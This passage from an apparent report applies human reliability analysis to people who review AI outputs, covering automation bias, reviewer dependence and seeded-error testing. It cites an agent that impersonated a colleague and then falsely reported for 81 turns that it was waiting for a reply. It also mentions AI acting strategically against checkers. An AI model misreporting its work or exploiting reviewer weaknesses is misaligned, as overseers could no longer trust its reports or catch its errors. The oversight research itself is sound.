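The first of these PSFs, AI reliability, could count the same weakness twice if it multiplies the operator's HEP, because the event tree already has a fork for whether the AI is right. Both can be used if the fork covers whether this particular piece of advice is right and the PSF covers how the AI's general record affects how closely the operator checks. But a better record might then, unexpectedly, make the operator more likely to miss an error.

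In Hildebrandt's preliminary sensitivity analysis, the AI's reliability and the operator's automation bias dominate the uncertainty in the results. He suggests first giving both pessimistic values and checking whether the AI still makes the plant safer. He stresses that all his numbers are illustrative. As of April 2026, he knew of no measured error rates for operators working with this kind of AI adviser in a nuclear setting, and he thinks simulator studies are needed to produce credible human error probabilities.

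### Where the existing methods fall short

Hildebrandt concludes that SPAR-H, IDHEAS-ECA and ATHEANA would all need changes to model the interaction between an operator and an AI adviser. In Nuclear AI Wiki's *SPAR-H*, he objects that the method's five levels of dependence link one human action to the next, but with an AI adviser the chance of error depends on whether the earlier action was correct, whether the AI's advice was correct and how the operator responded to that advice.

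Suppose an operator has misread a fault and is about to choose a remedy. The operator will probably persist with the misreading if the AI endorses it, but may reconsider if the AI correctly disagrees. A single level of dependence between the two human actions cannot represent both cases. An analyst could draw separate branches and choose a level for each, but SPAR-H's formulas can never lower the second HEP to reflect a correct warning. An event tree can hold the extra probabilities, but finding a value for each is harder.

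Hildebrandt prefers IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC method that divides a task into five mental and team functions. In *IDHEAS-ECA*, on the Nuclear AI Wiki, he reasons that the method's fifth function, teamwork, already covers interaction between crew members, so an analyst could treat the AI as another crew member.

This doesn't match the method's manual, in which the NRC calls the fifth function "interteam coordination" and limits it to interactions between teams, such as the control room crew and workers elsewhere in the plant. The manual explicitly excludes interactions within a crew, which belong to the other four functions. The label "teamwork" may come from an earlier NRC literature review, which used it for the fifth function. Hildebrandt's page also cites the report number of a different method in the same family. In a July 2026 conference paper, *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures,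 and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, he uses the correct name and number.

The correction changes where an analyst should put the AI. In the manual, one crew member checking another's work is part of detection, understanding, decision-making or action. An operator checking an AI's advice fits there too, unless the AI and the people running it form a separate team. This removes Hildebrandt's main reason for calling IDHEAS-ECA the most natural method to extend. His other reason is that the method separates the way a person fails (such as deciding wrongly) from the conditions that make the failure likely, so an analyst has a clear place for each effect of the AI. Its 20 conditions already include the reliability of information and how transparent a system is to the people using it. The NRC also describes the method as technology neutral and suitable for any engineered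 system in which humans have a role.

In Nuclear AI Wiki's *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations*, Hildebrandt recommends using the three methods in sequence. The analyst first uses ATHEANA to find situations in which the AI's advice would make a wrong action look right. Nuclear AI Wiki's *ATHEANA* lists the questions to ask: which plant conditions could lead the AI to give bad advice, how that advice would fit the operator's expectations, and what would make the operator follow it. The analyst then uses IDHEAS-ECA to identify how the operator's thinking could fail in those situations, and SPAR-H to calculate the HEP.

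The first step is the most convincing, because a reviewer's average performance is a poor guide if the AI's errors cluster in cases where they are hard to see. The last step is harder to justify, because IDHEAS-ECA already calculates a human error probability, while SPAR-H has the dependence problem that Hildebrandt himself identified and was the least consistent method in the US simulator study.

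### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 would be harmful. A reviewer checks each action before it runs and misses 10 percent of the harmful ones, so on average 1 gets through.

The organisation then adds a second reviewer, who checks everything the first one approved and would also miss 10 percent if working alone. How much this helps depends on the level of dependence between the two reviewers, and can be calculated with the THERP formulas given earlier.

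| Dependence between the reviewers | Second reviewer's chance of missing what the first missed | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| High | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

If the 10,000 actions are a month's work, a single reviewer lets through 12 harmful actions a year. An independent second reviewer would reduce that to 1.2, but a highly dependent one only to 6.6. A PRA requires yearly frequencies like these, and the analyst can combine them with later safeguards, such as the chance that someone can undo the action. Under high dependence, halving the second reviewer's own miss rate to 5 percent only lowers the yearly figure from 6.6 to 6.3. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second, or giving the second reviewer different evidence to check, would be more useful.

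If the first reviewer also wrongly rejects 2 percent of the harmless actions, they will block about 200 of them, along with the 9 harmful ones. About one blocked action in 23 is then harmful, and a reviewer who keeps hearing that the blocked actions were fine may become more lenient. A second reviewer with the same false-alarm rate, working independently, would block nearly 200 more harmless actions to stop, on average, 0.9 more harmful ones.

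The organisation might instead ask the second reviewer to recheck only the actions that the first one blocked. This would release almost all of the 200 harmless actions, but it would also make the system less safe. The second reviewer could not stop the harmful action already approved and, with a 10 percent miss rate, would release an average of 0.9 of the 9 harmful actions that the first reviewer had caught.

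A better AI does not necessarily improve the result either. If a new version proposes only 5 harmful actions in 10,000, but the first reviewer comes to trust it and misses 20 percent of them instead of 10 percent, one harmful action still gets through.

### Multiplying human and AI error rates

The calculation above multiplies the AI's error rate by m, the reviewer's miss rate on outputs the AI got wrong. Defining m this way means the calculation does not assume that the two rates are independent. However, m must reflect the errors this AI makes, because a reviewer who is good at catching a colleague's slips may be worse at catching a fluent, well-argued mistake.

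*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) does a similar calculation for laboratory safety, but it relies on a stronger assumption. The AI looks for hazards alongside a researcher, so nobody reviews the AI's work. Radpour objects to a benchmark's conclusion that AI models are unsafe for laboratories because they identified fewer than 70 percent of hazards. If a researcher misses 20 percent of hazards and the AI misses 30 percent, together they miss only 6 percent (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). If the researcher is tired and misses half, together they miss 15 percent. An AI that would fail the benchmark could therefore still make a laboratory much safer.

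Multiplying these two rates is valid only if the researcher and the AI miss hazards independently. Radpour argues that their errors are only weakly correlated, because an AI does not get tired or grow used to bad practice, but concedes that the most dangerous case is when people defer uncritically to an AI that is wrong. According to Stein, this could happen even without wrong advice, because reviewers may come to treat the AI's silence as evidence that nothing is wrong.

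THERP's dependence formulas give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose the researcher hears the AI's report first and acts on every hazard it names. Out of 100 hazards, the AI misses 30. With no dependence, the researcher misses 6 of those 30. With moderate dependence the researcher misses about 9, and with high dependence 18, which is hardly better than the 20 the researcher would miss working alone. With complete dependence, the researcher finds only the hazards the AI names and misses all 30, so the laboratory would be safer without the AI.

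## Do the methods' assumptions hold for people who check AI?

HRA specialists disagree about whether their methods work for systems that contain AI. *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) describes three difficulties. HRA methods sort work into fixed task types and conditions, and an AI system may not fit any of them. A person's task also changes as the AI takes over more of it, which can lead to over-reliance, boredom and lost skill. Finally, AI has indirect effects that an analyst may overlook, such as a constant need for retraining or a profession's loss of status.

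Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, is more confident. He argues that people's role in relation to a technology matters more than how engineers built it, so AI may not cause any failures that ordinary automation does not. Analysts can therefore keep using methods that start from the human role, as he thinks most modern ones do. Some researchers on AI oversight agree. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that one working group described the human-factors problems of AI oversight as "old human factors wine in a new bottle".

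The two positions differ less than they appear to. Skogstad and colleagues accept that existing PSFs could partly cover an AI system, since SPAR-H's ergonomics factor already includes the adequacy of software. But they object that nobody set the values in these methods with AI in mind. Bye asks whether people can still step in after a long period of only monitoring, and whether a generation that has only ever reviewed will be able to review well. The categories may therefore still apply, but the numbers are in doubt. An HEP from a control room applies to a reviewer of AI only if the error rate is stable, the reviewer is able to judge the work, errors are frequent enough to keep people alert, and the hazard does not change in response to the checker.

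### Is the error rate stable?

An HEP describes one task under stated conditions, but when people check AI, both the task and the conditions keep changing. An update to the model can change which mistakes it makes, so a reviewer who knew the old version's weak points has to learn new ones. Skogstad and colleagues point out that an AI system has to keep learning and changing to reach its full capabilities, so any analysis quickly goes out of date.

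Reviewers also change over time. Skogstad and colleagues describe a gradual drift in which the person trusts the system more, reacts more slowly and becomes less likely to take control. The organisation may still believe it has a human in the loop when in practice it no longer does. Stein expects a similar decline over months or years among people who review safety documents with AI, so the quality of oversight at launch may not predict its quality two years later.

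The best reply is that analysts can repeat the work when conditions change. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a proposal for overseeing AI that writes and tests software, Ghanem (2026) would repeat some of the key measurements after every change of model. Analysts could also use dynamic HRA, which simulates how a person's performance develops instead of assigning one fixed probability. Both options are sensible, but they take more work than they would in a control room, where equipment may stay the same for years. An organisation that gets a new model every few months may not get much use out of an estimate before it is out of date.

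### Can the reviewer judge the work?

Most of THERP's tabled values apply to qualified people who occasionally slip, not to reviewers who lack the knowledge or time to judge an output. For example, someone who checks contracts in a language they read badly will repeatedly miss the same kinds of errors, and so will a second reviewer with the same gap.

Reviewers may also lack the authority to act on what they see, or work to targets that discourage it, and a better screen layout would not fix either problem. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into categories. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's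 Robodebt scheme, staff were responsible for reviewing automated debt notices while working to targets that rewarded the number issued.

Even an expert with enough time may have no standard to check against. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that this is common with open-ended text from a language model. A summary of a police case might contain only true statements but leave out the evidence that matters most. An HEP needs a definition of failure, but reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether such a summary had failed.

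AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, add a further difficulty because an error may occur long before it shows. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs. The median error occurred 18 percent of the way through a run, and the median gap between the error and its first visible symptom was 67 percent of the run. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A person approving each step could have objected at the start, but would then have seen dozens of steps that looked harmless.

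The study did not test human reviewers, but in 72 percent of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. A reviewer with time to read the whole record might have noticed that evidence.

Analysts can represent a reviewer who cannot do the job. SPAR-H sets the human error probability at 1 when a person has too little time to act, and an analyst could do the same when a reviewer lacks knowledge or authority. The organisation could then claim credit for human review only on errors that its reviewers can recognise and stop, such as a wrong drug dose or a command to delete the wrong file. The risk model would show all other errors as unchecked.

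### Are errors frequent enough to keep people alert?

People search less carefully for things they rarely find. The EDPS calls this decline in vigilance well documented, and Stein warns that an aid with 95 percent accuracy may do the most damage after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical advice from AI, makes the same point about accurate language models. Skogstad and colleagues think analysts using HRA could easily be too optimistic about a person who hardly ever acts but must take over in an emergency.

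One reply is that rarer errors can make up for poorer checking. Suppose a reviewer misses 10 percent of a model's errors, and a new model makes only a tenth as many. Even if the reviewer stops checking, no more errors get through than before. With a smaller improvement, more errors could get through, and the remaining errors may be more serious. Another reply is that an organisation can keep its reviewers alert by deliberately adding errors to the work they check, which also lets it measure how many of those errors they catch.

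Analysts also assume that the hazard, such as a stuck valve, does not change in response to the person checking it. This assumption fails if an AI system acts strategically. Such behavior is closer to sabotage, which HRA calculations leave out.

### How often do people catch a machine's errors?

Stein reviews the main findings on automation bias, starting with cockpit simulations in the 1990s. In the simulator, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, though they had said they would not. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues reported that teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag. A human reliability analyst would expect this if both team members relied on the same system.

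Medical studies have measured the effect. Tsai and colleagues (2003) gave medical residents a computer's readings of heart traces. When the readings were deliberately wrong, the residents' accuracy fell from 57 to 48 percent. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased advice came with explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement over biased advice alone.

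*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received erroneous advice from a language model with physicians who received error-free advice. All had training in AI and could choose whether to use the model. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, lists the model as ChatGPT-4o and the dates as May to July 2025. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, the group with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent and the group with erroneous advice scored 14 points lower. This gap measures the effect of the errors, because both groups received AI advice, although the newsletter presents it as the effect of exposure to AI.

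Average performance can hide how well people check AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians with AI made better diagnoses than physicians with conventional resources, but were not clearly better than the AI alone. If physicians with AI are only as accurate as the AI alone, they introduce about as many errors as they remove. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) also found that physicians trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some correct ones.

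An HRA needs the failure rate on the cases that the AI gets wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts needed to calculate it. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent after they saw the AI's answers, but it fell on the 92 of 736 decisions where the AI was wrong.

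| Physicians' answers | All 736 decisions | The 92 decisions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong when working alone | 215 (29%) | 44 (48%) |
| Wrong after seeing the AI's answer | 128 (17%) | 61 (66%) |

The physicians' errors and the AI's errors were linked in two ways. The questions that the AI got wrong were also harder for the physicians, who, working alone, missed 48 percent of them, compared with 29 percent of all questions. Seeing the AI's wrong answer then raised their error rate on those questions to 66 percent. An analyst who started from the overall rate of 29 percent and assumed independence would have underestimated this rate by more than half. THERP's formula for high dependence, applied to the same 29 percent, gives 65 percent, close to the observed rate. However, one match doesn't validate the formula, and the analyst would have had to choose high dependence before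 seeing the result.

The AI's sources seemed to make its errors more persuasive. When physicians thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, they abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. These counts are small, and the researchers did not randomise which answers appeared to have support. The physicians were answering multiple-choice questions, not treating patients, and the AI was a fairly weak model by late 2026 standards. The exact rates may not carry over to other settings. However, the physicians had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which should have made them harder to mislead.

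Field data are harder to interpret. An external audit that the EDPS cites found that Spanish police followed VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. This could be automation bias, or the algorithm could be right 95 percent of the time. Nobody can tell without knowing which of its assessments were wrong.

Even less is known about people who approve an AI agent's actions. Ghanem hypothesizes that someone who has to approve every one of a large number of actions will catch fewer errors than someone who audits a sample, with the agent confined to limited, reversible actions. He also says what result would refute this.

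### Measuring a reviewer with seeded errors

An organisation can measure its own HEP instead of borrowing one. In a *seeded-error test*, it places known errors among the items under review and counts how many the reviewer catches. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals, then tells the screener whether they caught or missed each one. The EDPS suggests it as a model for keeping human overseers engaged. Stein recommends periodic blind tests of this kind for safety reviewers and would treat a falling detection rate as an early sign of automation bias.

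Bye's self-described "wild idea" is to give operators good and bad AI advice in random order to keep them alert. This would be a continuous seeded-error test. In a real control room, the system would have to withdraw the bad advice before anyone acted on it, so a simulator would be a safer place to start.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with tests of whether a reviewer catches errors. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that someone has told the reviewer about automation bias, but it doesn't measure how well the reviewer performs. Tests do, though they need specialist staff and their results may not apply in another setting. Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often an organisation should repeat the tests, for instance after an update to the AI or a change of staff.

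The number of seeded errors determines how low a miss rate the test can support. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of catching all of n independent errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound, which is the largest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score. This bound is close to 3/n, so a reviewer who catches all of 30 seeded errors could still be missing about 10 percent. To support a miss rate below 1 percent, a reviewer has to catch all of about 300 seeded errors.

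| Miss rate the test should support | Seeded errors needed with no misses | Seeded errors needed with one miss | Items to review if 1 in 100 is seeded, with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 30 | 47 | 3,000 |
| Below 1% | 300 | 475 | 30,000 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 300,000 |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 3,000,000 |

Testing can therefore support moderate claims about a reviewer's reliability but not extreme ones. Bye writes that AI engineers may accept 94 percent correct answers, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. A reviewer who had to make up the whole difference could miss only about one in 60,000 of the AI's wrong answers. To support that claim, the reviewer would have to catch about 180,000 seeded errors without a miss.

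Even the 1 percent claim would take one reviewer 150 working days to test, at 200 items a day for 30,000 items, and the AI might change in that time. Thirty reviewers could split the items, with ten seeded errors each, but the result would then apply only to their average miss rate. That average could be 1 percent even if one reviewer missed 30 percent of errors and the other 29 missed none.

The organisation could finish sooner by seeding 1 item in 20. The reviewer would then meet errors much more often than in ordinary work and would probably be more alert, so the measured miss rate would be lower than the ordinary one. This problem disappears if the organisation seeds at that rate permanently, because the test conditions are then the normal ones. The test must also count how often the reviewer rejects correct items.

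Reviewers may know they are being tested. This is a serious flaw in an occasional, announced exam, where people can make a special effort for a day. It matters less if errors are seeded continuously and look like real ones, because reviewers then have to treat every item as a possible test. But if the seeded errors have a recognisable style, reviewers may learn to spot the style and get no better at finding real errors. Ghanem also advises keeping the test items confidential and changing them regularly, because an adversary who learns them can work around them.

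Seeded errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. A person who invents an error tends to choose something clearly wrong, whereas a language model's own errors may be fluent and plausible. Ghanem proposes measuring the difference by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by the miss rate on independently seeded errors. If the reviewer misses 6 percent of the AI's errors and 2 percent of the seeded ones, the ratio is 3. A test that supports a miss rate below 1 percent on seeded errors would then support only a miss rate below about 3 percent on the AI's own errors.

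To calculate the ratio, the organisation has to find real errors that the reviewer missed, for example by having experts recheck a sample of approved outputs more slowly. When missed errors are rare, the experts have to recheck thousands of outputs, and they may miss some errors themselves.
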